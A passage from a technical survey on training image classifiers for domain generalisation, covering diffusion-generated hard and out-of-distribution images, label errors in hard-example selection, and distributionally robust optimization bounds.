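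An explicit safeguard would reject any altered picture that no longer shows its original class. Volpi and Murino formulate this as a constraint that uses an oracle, a perfect judge of what a picture shows, but leave it to future work. People could judge a small number of pictures, but AdvST makes 10,000 new ones in each of 50 epochs in its digit experiment alone. An automatic judge would have to recognise the class despite the alteration, and a classifier that could do that reliably would already have the robustness that the training is meant to produce.

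## Generating hard and out-of-distribution images

A generative model can turn a photograph of a standing giraffe into a picture of one lying down in snow, which rotating or recolouring the photograph can't do. A search for hard pictures can therefore cover far more variations with a generative model than with AdvST's 12 operations. But the label is less certain, because the picture no longer has to start from a photograph of a giraffe.

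### How a diffusion model makes and edits pictures

The methods below use diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. Each training example mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The noise level t runs from almost none to almost nothing else, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 along the way. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a text c, and learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the clean picture:

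$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To make a picture from the prompt "a photo of a giraffe", the program works backwards from noise:

1. Turn the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, with a text encoder.
2. Start from pure random noise.
3. Predict the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. This pushes the picture towards the prompt.
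4. Estimate the clean picture, then mix it with slightly less noise than before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, often about 50 times, until no noise is left.

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) edits a real picture by adding noise up to an intermediate level and denoising from there, instead of starting from pure noise. The noise wipes out fine detail but leaves the broad layout, and the model fills in new detail. Adding more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the original. For turning rough coloured strokes into realistic scenes, starting 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise worked well.

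Software usually offers this choice as a strength setting between 0 and 1. In Hugging Face's *Image-to-image* guide, the default is 0.8, and at 1 the software essentially ignores the original picture. Values close to 1 allow a lot of variation but produce pictures that don't match the original in meaning, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*.

For augmentation, the strength also determines whether the label comes from the original photograph or from the prompt. At 0.3, editing a photograph of a giraffe might change the animal's coat and the grass, but the outline still comes from the photograph. At 0.9, little of the original animal remains, so the image shows a giraffe only if the generator followed the prompt. Neither procedure uses a classifier, so both are random augmentation on their own.

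### Varied images, hard images and outliers

Papers use "out-of-distribution" and "hard" for generated pictures that serve three different aims:

| Aim | Example when "giraffe" is a known class | What the classifier learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Varied images of known classes | A giraffe in snow | Answer "giraffe" |
| Hard images of known classes | A giraffe that the current model calls a zebra | Answer "giraffe" |
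| Outliers | An animal that belongs to none of the known classes | Reject the picture |

Much of the confusion comes from the similar names of two research problems. In out-of-distribution generalisation, which includes domain generalisation, a model should confidently recognise known classes under new conditions. In out-of-distribution detection, it should detect that a picture belongs to no known class and refuse to classify it.

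Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, make both kinds of picture with nearly the same machinery. Their main method, Dream-OOD, makes outliers. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on 5 billion captioned web images. The difficulty is that nobody can write a prompt for "something just outside the known classes", so Dream-OOD works with embeddings instead:

1. Train an image encoder so that the embedding of each training picture lies close to the text embedding of its class name. Pictures of hens then form a cluster around the word "hen".
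2. Find pictures at the edge of the clusters. For each embedding, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training pictures. A large distance means that the picture has few close neighbours.
3. Around each such edge point $z_i$, draw several new embeddings $v \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I)$ and keep the one farthest from the training data.
4. Give v to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name's embedding, and generate a picture from it.

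As σ² grows, the images generated around a class such as "jellyfish" or "ladybug" gradually stop looking like that class. Du and colleagues generated 1,000 outliers per class for 100 ImageNet classes. The outliers have no class label during training, and an extra loss term trains the network to separate them from real training images.

The test measured the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of pictures from known classes. Dream-OOD averaged 38.8%, against 41.2% for the best rival method. Accuracy on the known classes was 87.5%, compared with 87.6% from ordinary training, so learning to reject outliers did not improve recognition of known classes, at least on ordinary photographs.

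Their variant Dream-ID reverses the choice in steps 2 and 3. It starts from images with close neighbours, draws new embeddings with a small σ², and gives each generated image the label of its starting point. Du and colleagues report better accuracy after training on these images, including on ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2. But Dream-ID samples near the middle of each cluster without checking the classifier's loss. It produces varied images of known classes, so comparing it with RandAugment doesn't test worst-case selection.

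Confusing these aims can do harm. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that small changes to Dream-OOD's embeddings can have unpredictable effects, so that some of its outliers are very far from the known classes and others still show them. An "outlier" that still shows a jellyfish trains the model to reject jellyfish. Their method steers denoising towards images that get low scores for every known class, or whose features lie far from the training data. With larger steps, the images drift in style and domain as well as content, which they count as an advantage. This could be a serious problem for domain generalisation, because the model could learn to reject cartoons of known animals that it should recognise.

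Other outlier methods deliberately change the content that defines an image's class but preserve details such as the background, as in *Diffusion-Based Semantic-Discrepant Outlier Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon et al., 2023). A useful hard image of a known class keeps the content that defines the class and changes the other details.

### Guiding the denoising by a classifier's loss

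To make generation seek difficulty, a program can consult the classifier at every denoising step. It takes the current estimate of the clean picture, computes the classifier's loss under the intended label y, and works out which change to the noisy picture would raise that loss. It then shifts the predicted noise accordingly:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{\nabla_{x_t} S}{\lVert\nabla_{x_t} S\rVert}, \qquad S = \ell(f(\hat{x}_0),\,y)$$

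Here s sets how strongly the classifier influences the image. This is gradient ascent, as in ADA, except that the diffusion model keeps moving the image back towards one that looks natural.

The result can again be speckle. *NatADiff* (Collins, French et al., 2025) shows that pictures made with and without this kind of guidance can look almost identical. The generator pushes the picture towards looking natural and the classifier's gradient pushes it towards causing an error, and a nearly invisible pattern on an ordinary picture does both.

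NatADiff changes the guidance in two ways. It averages the classifier's scores over transformed copies of the picture, because rotations, crops and shifts disrupt most invisible patterns. It also adds a prompt that names both the true class and a wrong one. To generate a burger that the classifier mistakes for a banana, it takes part of the guidance from "banana and burger". The idea is that natural errors often come from misleading cues, as when a model that associates sharks with the ocean fails on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff chooses the wrong class either at random or by finding the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one. A picture takes about 103 seconds to generate.

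When NatADiff attacked ResNet-50 using wrong classes similar in meaning to the correct ones, 99.3% of its images fooled that model. They also fooled eight other classifiers that weren't used to generate them, at rates of 45% to 72%, compared with 30% to 44% for plain loss guidance. A standard pixel attack fooled ResNet-50 just as reliably but fooled the other eight only 4% to 12% of the time, barely above their error rates on unaltered photographs. So NatADiff's images don't rely only on weaknesses specific to ResNet-50.

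The transfer rates don't measure whether the pictures still show their requested class, because any other answer counts as a success. If the burger has turned into a banana, every good classifier will label it "banana", and the picture counts as a perfect attack. If the picture shows both, "banana" isn't really wrong. Collins and colleagues found a related problem when they attacked ViT-H, a large and relatively robust network, with random wrong classes. The generator struggled, visible artefacts appeared, and the average success rate rose to 73%, a figure they call artificially inflated.

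Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, add safeguards for the label. Their method, RiskyDiff, uses a generator that accepts an image embedding as well as a text embedding:

1. Compute CLIP embeddings of the validation pictures in a class, and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
2. Train a small network to predict from an embedding whether the classifier will make a mistake.
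3. Draw embeddings from the Gaussian until the small network predicts a mistake.
4. Generate a picture from that embedding and the class name, using loss guidance with an extra term that rewards agreement with the class name.

The score that guides the denoising becomes

$$S = \ell(f(\hat{x}_0),\,y) + \lambda\; h(\hat{x}_0)\cdot y_{\text{text}}$$

where h is CLIP's image encoder, $y_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's embedding of the class name, and λ weights their similarity. Unlike ADA's feature penalty, the added term doesn't depend on the classifier under attack, so it can object when a picture drifts to another class. It only nudges the generation, though, and doesn't reject pictures that fail.

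Yu and colleagues measured the effect of guidance strength on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 classes in settings such as grass, water and dim light. They held λ at 0.0001 and recorded how often ResNet-50 misclassified the generated pictures:

| Guidance strength s | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 6.9% | 8.6% | 21.4% | 40.2% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 73.8% |

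Above 20, many more pictures lost their class, including aeroplanes that no longer looked like aeroplanes, so the rising error rate reflects both harder pictures and wrong labels. With s at 10, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the error rate from 40.2% to 15.9%. Some of that drop may come from better labels and some from easier pictures.

They judge the labels by looking at examples and by checking whether retraining on the pictures helps, but they don't report what fraction of the labels are wrong. Testing the pictures on other networks gives a rough indication, because most good classifiers should misclassify a picture that no longer shows its class. On NICO++, three other networks misclassified only 6% to 13% of the pictures made to fool ResNet-50, so most of the labels are probably right. But most of the errors were therefore specific to ResNet-50, which makes the pictures less informative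 about general difficulty. On ImageNet, the same three designs misclassified 39% to 43% of the pictures, which could be due to real difficulty, wrong labels or both.

*Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) guides generation with a score for how much a generated example would influence the classifier, rather than with the classifier's loss. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the paper proves that raising this score moves examples towards the decision boundary. Images near the boundary can be very informative when their labels are right, but they are also the most likely to change class when their content changes slightly.

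### Searching captions in the Goldilocks Zone

A program can also search over descriptions without changing the denoising. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) do this in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* to build difficult test sets. The "Goldilocks zone" refers to images that differ from the originals more than images altered by pixel attacks do, but less than sketches or cartoons do.

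For image classification, the search starts from a template such as "a photo of a dragonfly". It uses the label of an existing test picture but not the picture itself. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model proposes ten new captions. In the first round, each one adds another subject, changes the object's appearance or changes the setting. The class name must stay, and changes of style such as "a sketch of" are not allowed.
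2. A perplexity filter discards captions that read unnaturally.
3. SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, makes one picture from each remaining caption.
4. An object detector discards every picture in which it can't find a dragonfly.
5. A surrogate model, a classifier that stands in for the models under test, computes its loss on the remaining pictures. The caption of the picture with the highest loss becomes the starting point for the next round.

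Perplexity measures how badly a second language model predicts a text of n words:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

The limit is 80, so on average each word may be about as hard to predict as a choice among 80 equally likely words.

The search runs for three rounds, and each round keeps the earlier changes. In one example, the first round puts the dragonfly in front of a blurred pond, the second adds tiny planets orbiting it, and the third perches it on a porcelain teacup. The perplexity filter allows the planets because it checks whether a caption is fluent, and a fluent caption can describe an impossible scene.

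Sivakumar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested it and eight stronger models on five datasets of objects, food, cars, scenes and textures. Accuracy fell by about 45%. In a smaller ImageNet comparison with four classifiers, average accuracy was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Using other classifiers as surrogates also produced large drops, so the difficulty isn't specific to ResNet-50. On the classes of ImageNet-A, the models' average accuracy was 22.6% on third-round pictures and 27.1% on ImageNet-A itself.

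The method provides evidence that good classifiers can fail on pictures of known classes. ResNet-50s trained adversarially or with earlier methods for handling domain shift did no better than an ordinary one, which shows a gap in existing training methods. But the method only tests models, so it doesn't show whether training on Goldilocks pictures would close that gap. Because the search forbids changes of style, it also provides little evidence about sketches or paintings.

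The results also don't isolate the effect of selecting for difficulty. Images generated from the plain template "a photo of a [class name]" reduced accuracy by no more than one point, but the first-round images differ from these both in their scenes and in being the hardest candidates. Comparing the hardest candidate with a random one that passed the same filters would test selection alone.

Adding a second subject lowered accuracy much more than changing the object's appearance or the setting. Among the edits that all six surrogates chose as hardest, the most common was adding a hot-air balloon. This complicates the results because "balloon" is itself an ImageNet class. If a picture shows both a dragonfly and a balloon, a classifier that can give only one answer isn't clearly wrong to choose the balloon. The detector can't catch this problem, because the dragonfly is in the picture.

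### Wrong labels and artefacts

Even without a generator, selecting pictures that models get wrong collects wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. Suppose that a share π of all the labels is wrong, a share f of the pictures passes the selection, and a share c of the wrongly labelled pictures passes it. The share of wrong labels among the selected pictures is then

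$$\theta = \frac{\pi\,c}{f}$$

Of all the labels, 11.1% are wrong. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures, and 28% of those have wrong labels. According to the formula, the selection keeps about 63% of the wrongly labelled pictures but only 20% of the correctly labelled ones. Stricter selection makes matters worse:

| Pictures selected | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
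| All | 11.1% |
| Misclassified by one ResNet-50 | 28% |
| Misclassified by four models, the rule used to build ImageNet-D | 41% |
| Misclassified by all 66 supervised classifiers | 61% |

Guo applied ImageNet-D's rule to real photographs, but ImageNet-D is a test set of generated pictures, so the 41% isn't an estimate of the errors in ImageNet-D. The rates for generated pictures will depend on how often the generator gets the class wrong.

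Sivakumar and colleagues compared their detector's judgments with those of seven people on 699 generated pictures. The detector passed 79 pictures in which people didn't see the object and rejected 99 in which they did. The paper gives a figure of 84% for the detector, but calls it recall (the share of good pictures that pass) in one place and precision (the share of passed pictures that are good) in another. The object was missing from about 13% of the passed pictures if 84% is the recall, or about 16% if it is the precision.

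The share of pictures missing their object could be higher among the hardest ones, since a missing object tends to raise the loss. But after one round the four classifiers still averaged 77% accuracy, so at most about a quarter of those pictures are likely to have lost the object. By the third round, accuracy is too low to give a useful limit. An unknown part of the accuracy drop therefore comes from classifiers that were right to disagree with the label. The 99 rejected pictures may also include good hard examples, because the detector is likely to reject a picture in which the object, such as a dragonfly, is present but hard to see.

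The plain-template test shows that classifiers cope well with simple generated pictures, but it doesn't rule out artefacts in complex ones, because a caption with a dragonfly, a pond, planets and a teacup is harder to draw. When Sivakumar and colleagues swapped the generator, first-round accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 77.0%, so some of the difficulty must depend on how a generator draws the scene, whether through artefacts, missing objects or a different composition.

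Different checks catch different mistakes:

| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | A missing object | A second object that is also a valid answer | About 13% to 16% of passed pictures lacked the object |
| CLIP text-image score | A picture far from the class name | A close relative, such as a tiger labelled "cat" | Yu and colleagues report no rate of wrong labels |
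| Two vision-language models that must agree | A wrong class, including some subtle cases | Many wrong labels on unusual pictures | Found 68% of wrong labels on hard ImageNet photographs; 86% of their objections were right |
| One human annotator | Missing objects and visible artefacts | Fine distinctions between classes | Missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels; rejected no correct ones |

The last two rows come from Guo's tests on real photographs. The vision-language models did much worse on other sets, such as ImageNet-A, where they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator found. A CLIP score is also less reliable when the generator itself relies on CLIP, as RiskyDiff's does, because if CLIP confuses two classes, the error can affect both the generated image and the score used to check it.

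Human review isn't perfect either. Guo's annotator marked 28% of the pictures as unclear, and hard pictures are bound to produce many such cases. But human review can keep selection for difficulty from filling a dataset with wrong labels. ImageNet-A's makers picked the final photographs by hand, and the annotator found that 10% of the labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole.

Some pictures remain difficult even after their labels are carefully checked. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings agreed that the picture showed only its labelled class. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on the full selection and 44% on the checked pictures. Wrong and ambiguous labels had made the selection look harder than it was, but the models still got more than half of the checked pictures wrong.

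## What theory guarantees for random and worst-case training

Nobody can measure the loss on an unseen target domain during training, so theorists look for an upper bound on that loss that training can lower. Random and worst-case augmentation each have such a bound, but the bounds require different assumptions about the target domain.

### Two bounds and a toy case

Let Q be the target distribution and $\mathcal{U}$ the uncertainty set. If Q belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, then

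$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$$

because Q is one of the distributions that the right-hand side ranges over.

For random augmentation, let $p_{\text{aug}}$ be the density of the augmented training data and q the density of the target data. If q is at most B times $p_{\text{aug}}$ everywhere, and the loss is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \int \ell\,q \;\le\; B\int \ell\,p_{\text{aug}} = B\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{aug}}[\ell]$$

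B is large when pictures like those in the target domain are rare in the augmented data. Suppose the target domain consists of source pictures that have been rotated and then solarized. RandAugment with N = 2 draws that sequence once in 196 times, so B is 196 if each sequence always makes the same change. If a model's average error on augmented pictures is 1%, the bound on its target error is 196%, which guarantees nothing because error can't exceed 100%. For pencil sketches, no useful B exists, because RandAugment's operations don't turn photographs into sketches. A worst-case search over the same operations doesn't give a guarantee for sketches either, because they lie outside its uncertainty set.

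A toy case shows how the two objectives can disagree. There are ten equally likely transformations and two models to choose from:

| | Error under each of nine transformations | Error under the tenth | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 44% | 8% | 44% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Random training selects A, which has the lower mean, and worst-case training selects B. The better choice depends on how often the tenth transformation occurs in the target domain. If its share is p, A's error is 4% + 40% × p, which reaches B's 10% at p = 15%. A is therefore better if the target has the same even mix as the training data, and B is better if the tenth transformation makes up a fifth of the target pictures. If the target involves an eleventh transformation, neither bound applies.

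The two objectives agree if some third model makes no errors under any of the ten transformations, because both then select it. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) proves a version of this for finite training sets. When such a model exists, ordinary training on every transformed copy of every picture is enough, with no search for the worst case.

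In practice, random augmentation doesn't produce every possible copy of a picture during training. With 196 sequences and 200 passes through the data, there is about a 36% chance that a particular sequence is never applied to a given picture. With the 9.4 million sequences of Volpi and Murino, nearly all are never applied to it. A search can then help just by finding the informative copies sooner, even if a single model could handle them all.

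Worst-case training has a weakness when one transformation makes the pictures unrecognisable. If the tenth transformation turned every digit into a blank square, every model would err on about 90% of those pictures. The worst-case error would then stay at about 90% however well a model did under the other nine, so minimising it would not favour models that did better on them. Montasser and colleagues also analyse an alternative, from earlier work by Agarwal and Zhang, that compares the error under each transformation with the lowest error achievable under that transformation.

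### One change for the whole domain or one for each picture

A new microscope changes the colour of every slide in much the same way. Montasser and colleagues study this kind of shift, in which a single transformation T applies to the whole distribution:

$$\min_h \; \sup_{T}\; \Pr\big[h(T(x))\ne y\big]$$

ADA and AdvST instead search for a separate change for each picture, so the maximum is taken for each picture before averaging. The result is always at least as high as when one change applies to every picture, and the difference can be large enough to reverse the choice between models. If Model B fails on a different tenth of the pictures under each of the ten transformations, it fails on every picture under one of them, so its error in a picture-by-picture search is 100%. Model A's is at most 9 × 4% + 44% = 80%. Model A would then be chosen, even though B has the lower worst-case error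 when the same change applies to the whole domain. Volpi and Murino's search scores each sequence on 1,000 pictures at once, so it is closer to the objective of Montasser and colleagues.

Their main theorem concerns how many training pictures make the guarantee reliable. Training minimises the worst-case error on m pictures, and with probability 1 − δ, the resulting classifier's true worst-case error is within ε of the best possible if m is of the order

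$$\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available classifiers, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations, and $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ contains every combination of one transformation followed by one classifier. The VC dimension, vc, is the largest number of inputs that a set of two-class classifiers can label in every possible way. Montasser and colleagues construct cases where adding transformations raises it from 1 to any chosen number.

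It doesn't rise at all for linear transformations, such as rotations and shifts, if the classifier starts by multiplying the pixels by an unrestricted matrix. Rotating an image and then multiplying by a matrix is the same as multiplying by another matrix, so the combined classifier was already available. Montasser and colleagues extend this result to convolutional networks such as ResNets, but their proof doesn't quite cover them. A convolutional layer allows only certain matrices, and a rotation followed by a convolution is usually not a convolution.

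The theorem also gives no useful accuracy guarantee for the networks in these experiments, because standard bounds on a network's VC dimension grow with its number of parameters. A ResNet-18 has more than 11 million parameters, while PACS has fewer than 10,000 images. The theorem does still support the form of the objective.

### The dual form behind ADA

ADA's uncertainty set is a region around the source in feature space, with a penalty γ in place of a fixed limit. The duality result that makes the search practical is

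$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0)\big]$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0) = \sup_x\big\{\ell(f_\theta(x),y_0)-\gamma\,c_\theta(x,x_0)\big\}$$

It holds because the distribution P can be treated as a set of destinations for the source pictures, and each destination can be chosen independently. The distance D is the average cost of the moves, so the left-hand side is an average of one score per picture. The best plan therefore gives every picture its own best destination.

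The result leads to a guarantee for any target distribution Q:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\,D_\theta(Q,P_0)+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]$$

In the invented giraffe example for AdvST, the penalty strength was 10, and the last step had a score of 0.74 and a feature distance of 0.138. If 0.74 were the average best score over all source pictures, the average loss on a target domain at that distance would be at most 10 × 0.138 + 0.74 = 2.12. Guessing evenly among the seven PACS classes gives a loss of 1.95, so the guarantee would be useless until training had lowered the score.

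Volpi and colleagues also show what the search does when the penalty is strong. To a first approximation, it adds a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\phi_\gamma \approx \ell + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\lVert w_y-\sum_j p_j w_j\Big\rVert^2$$

Apart from its sign, the combination of class weights $w_j$ and predicted probabilities $p_j$ between the bars is the one that determines how far ADA moves a picture's features, so the extra term is also small when the model is confident and right. (The paper prints 1/γ, but the factor of ½ in its transport cost gives 1/(2γ).)

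This approximation depends on conditions that the experiments probably don't meet. One is that γ must exceed twice the length of the longest weight vector times the sum of all the weight vectors' lengths. For ten classes with weight vectors of length 1, γ would have to exceed 20, but the largest value in ADA's digit experiments was 1. Another is that every possible feature vector must come from some picture, which is impossible if the last hidden layer can't output negative numbers, as in many networks.

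### When the distance depends on the model

ADA measures distance with the features of the network it is training, so its uncertainty set changes at every training step. Training can therefore lower the worst-case objective without making the classifier more robust. For example, multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction the same but makes every squared feature distance 100 times larger. With γ fixed, the search must then stay much closer to the source, so the objective falls.

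ADA's training step doesn't directly exploit this loophole, because it leaves out part of the gradient. At the hard picture $x^\star$, the full gradient of the robust loss would be

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x^\star),y_0)\;-\;\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\, c_\theta(x^\star,x_0)$$

and ADA uses only the part before the minus sign. That is probably the better choice in practice, since the missing part would reward the network for stretching its features. But it means that ADA isn't strictly minimising the objective in its theory.

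The guarantee is also partly circular, because the network's predictions depend only on the features. If sketches lie close to photographs of the same class in feature space, the network already handles them almost as well as photographs. If it handles sketches badly, they probably lie far from the photographs, and the term $\gamma D_\theta$ is large. Determining which case applies requires target pictures.

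An approximate search weakens the guarantee further. Gradient ascent can stop at a picture that is hard but not the hardest, and the average score is then too low to serve as an upper bound, which must be at least as high as the true maximum. If the search always came within 0.1 of the maximum, adding 0.1 would repair the bound, but neither ADA nor AdvST has a proof that its search stays within any such margin for deep networks. AdvST's stopping rule limits the size of the last step but not the remaining distance to the maximum.

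### Checking AdvST's proposition

Zheng and colleagues argue that AdvST also solves a DRO problem. Its uncertainty set contains distributions $Q_\psi$, each made by drawing a chain of operations τ at random from G and applying it with the settings in ψ. Their Proposition 1 states, in the notation used above,

$$\sup_{\psi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q_\psi}[\ell]-\lambda W(Q_\psi,P_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim G}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{\omega}\big(\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x;\omega)),y)-\lambda\,d_\theta(\tau(x;\omega),x)\big)\Big]$$

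where W is the Wasserstein distance in feature space. The proof has two gaps.

It treats the distance from the source to a mixture as the average of the distances to the mixture's parts, but the mixture can be closer to the source than that average. For example, suppose half the digits in the source domain are light and half are dark. One chain makes every digit light, another makes every digit dark, and each applies half the time. Together they reproduce the source exactly, so the mixture's distance is zero, but each chain alone changes half of the digits. The average of the separate distances is therefore too high, which makes the right-hand side too low.

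The proof also moves the maximum inside the average over pictures. On the left-hand side, each chain uses one set of settings for all pictures, while on the right, every picture gets its own. Suppose that darkening raises the loss on one picture from 0 to 2 and brightening does the same to another. Ignoring the penalty, a shared brightness setting can reach an average loss of only 1, but separate settings reach 2, so the right-hand side is too high. Since the two errors go in opposite directions, neither side is a reliable bound on the other.

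The equality holds for a slightly different problem, in which each picture has its own settings for each chain. The penalty must also measure how far each picture actually moved, rather than the least total movement that would turn the original collection into the new one. Each picture's term can then be maximized separately, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima, as in ADA's dual. AdvST's algorithm chooses settings separately for each picture, so the algorithm is reasonable and the mismatch is in the stated theorem.

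The corrected version still bounds the average loss on a target domain made by applying the chains in the proportions set by G. That loss is at most the right-hand side plus λ times the average distance that the domain's pictures moved. The bound holds whether the settings differ from picture to picture or each chain uses one setting for all its pictures.

AdvST searches for the worst settings but draws the chains at random, so its guarantee is worst-case over settings and average over chains. This makes the guarantee weaker for a domain that uses only one chain. Each single-operation chain comes up on average once in 36 draws, so for a domain that only rotates its pictures, the bound resembles the random one with B = 36.

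AdvST's training also departs from the theory by averaging the loss over old and new worst cases. Once its pool of synthetic domains is full, only a fifth to a half of the images in the pool were hard for a recent version of the network.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

A bound is only useful if its uncertainty set includes the target domain and excludes most domains that will never occur. Montasser and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, some transformation turns any given source distribution into any given target distribution. A rich enough family of transformations therefore covers every shift in how pictures look, but it can also include ones that turn photographs of giraffes into sketches of horses while keeping the label "giraffe".

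| How to draw the set | Target domains it can include | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the source data | The same kinds of picture in other proportions | No new kinds of picture |
| Limit the distance in feature space | Domains whose features lie close to the source | The distance depends on the model |
| List permitted transformations | Source pictures after a listed change | Nothing off the list |
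| Limit a generator's loss on the source data | Mixtures of source-like pictures and other output | The limit doesn't exclude meaningless output |

Reweighting is common in DRO because it has simple solutions. It often uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The usual version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert P_0)$, is infinite if P contains anything that the source lacks. If the source contains only photographs, then any distribution within a finite KL limit can have a higher proportion of giraffes but cannot include sketches.

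Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, draw the set with a generator instead. Their method, GAS-DRO, solves

$$\min_w\;\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\theta}[f(w,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta,P_0)\le\epsilon$$

where w holds the predictor's parameters, f is its loss, and $P_\theta$ is the distribution that the generator produces. J is the generator's own training loss on the source data. For a diffusion model, it measures how well the model removes noise from source examples. Training alternates between the two sides:

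1. Adjust the generator to raise the predictor's loss, minus μ times J.
2. Raise μ if J is over the budget ε, and lower it if J is under. Repeat both steps K times.
3. Generate a dataset and update the predictor on it.
4. Return to step 1 with the new predictor.

Adjusting the generator uses reinforcement learning, with the denoising steps as actions and the predictor's loss as the reward.

Wen and Yang prove that J bounds the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\Vert P_\theta)$, up to terms that don't depend on the generator's parameters. This divergence penalises a generator for missing source examples, but not for adding new ones. If half of the generator's output matches the source and the other half is sketches, it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\Vert P_0)$ is infinite.

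The KL limit alone doesn't support their conclusion that the budget keeps the generated data consistent with the source. If the generator's other half were meaningless noise, the divergence would still be 0.69. If the output is realistic, the generator's architecture and training must be the reason. For classification, the generated examples also need labels, and a limit of this kind could also allow some wrong labels.

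A domain of pure sketches isn't in the set either, because a generator that makes only sketches never produces photographs. Any mixture in the set must keep a large share of source-like pictures. If the divergence is at most 0.1, that share is at least $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, which leaves at most 9.5% for sketches. The density bound then applies with B = 1/0.095, so the loss on sketches is at most about 10.5 times the worst-case loss. GAS-DRO can include pictures unlike the source data, but its guarantee for an entirely new domain can be weak.

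Wen and Yang show that the error of the inner search shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, but their proof assumes that each generator update is the exact best response to the current μ. This is the hardest step, and reinforcement learning on a diffusion model doesn't guarantee it. Even with a good inner search, the predictor is only guaranteed to approach a point where small adjustments stop helping, which may not be the best solution. If the generator can't imitate the true worst target domain, there is a further error that grows with the mismatch.

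The main experiment concerns electricity, not pictures. Wen and Yang trained predictors of emissions on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, then tested them on 14 sets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error:

| Training method | Average | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
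| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Diffusion-generated data without a worst-case search | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO, a generator within a KL set | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| DRAGEN, a Wasserstein set in a generator's internal space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Training on generated data without a search accounts for about 62% of GAS-DRO's improvement in average error over ordinary training, and GAS-DRO's search and training procedure account for the other 38%. Training on generated data alone also gave a lower average error than a worst-case search over the Wasserstein set, so the kind of variation seems to matter at least as much as selecting for difficulty. On the worst test set, though, generated data alone helped much less, and most of the improvement came from GAS-DRO's search and training procedure.

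These figures have little independent support so far. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, reported the same averages for an earlier version of the method, so the two papers amount to one experiment. The 2026 paper also reports an advantage in classifying digits from MNIST and USPS, but those datasets are very similar. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, apply the same kind of set to planning computing capacity for language models, where it beat other DRO methods in simulation. None of this tests a shift as large as the one from photographs to sketches.

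### Flat minima and pictures close to the original

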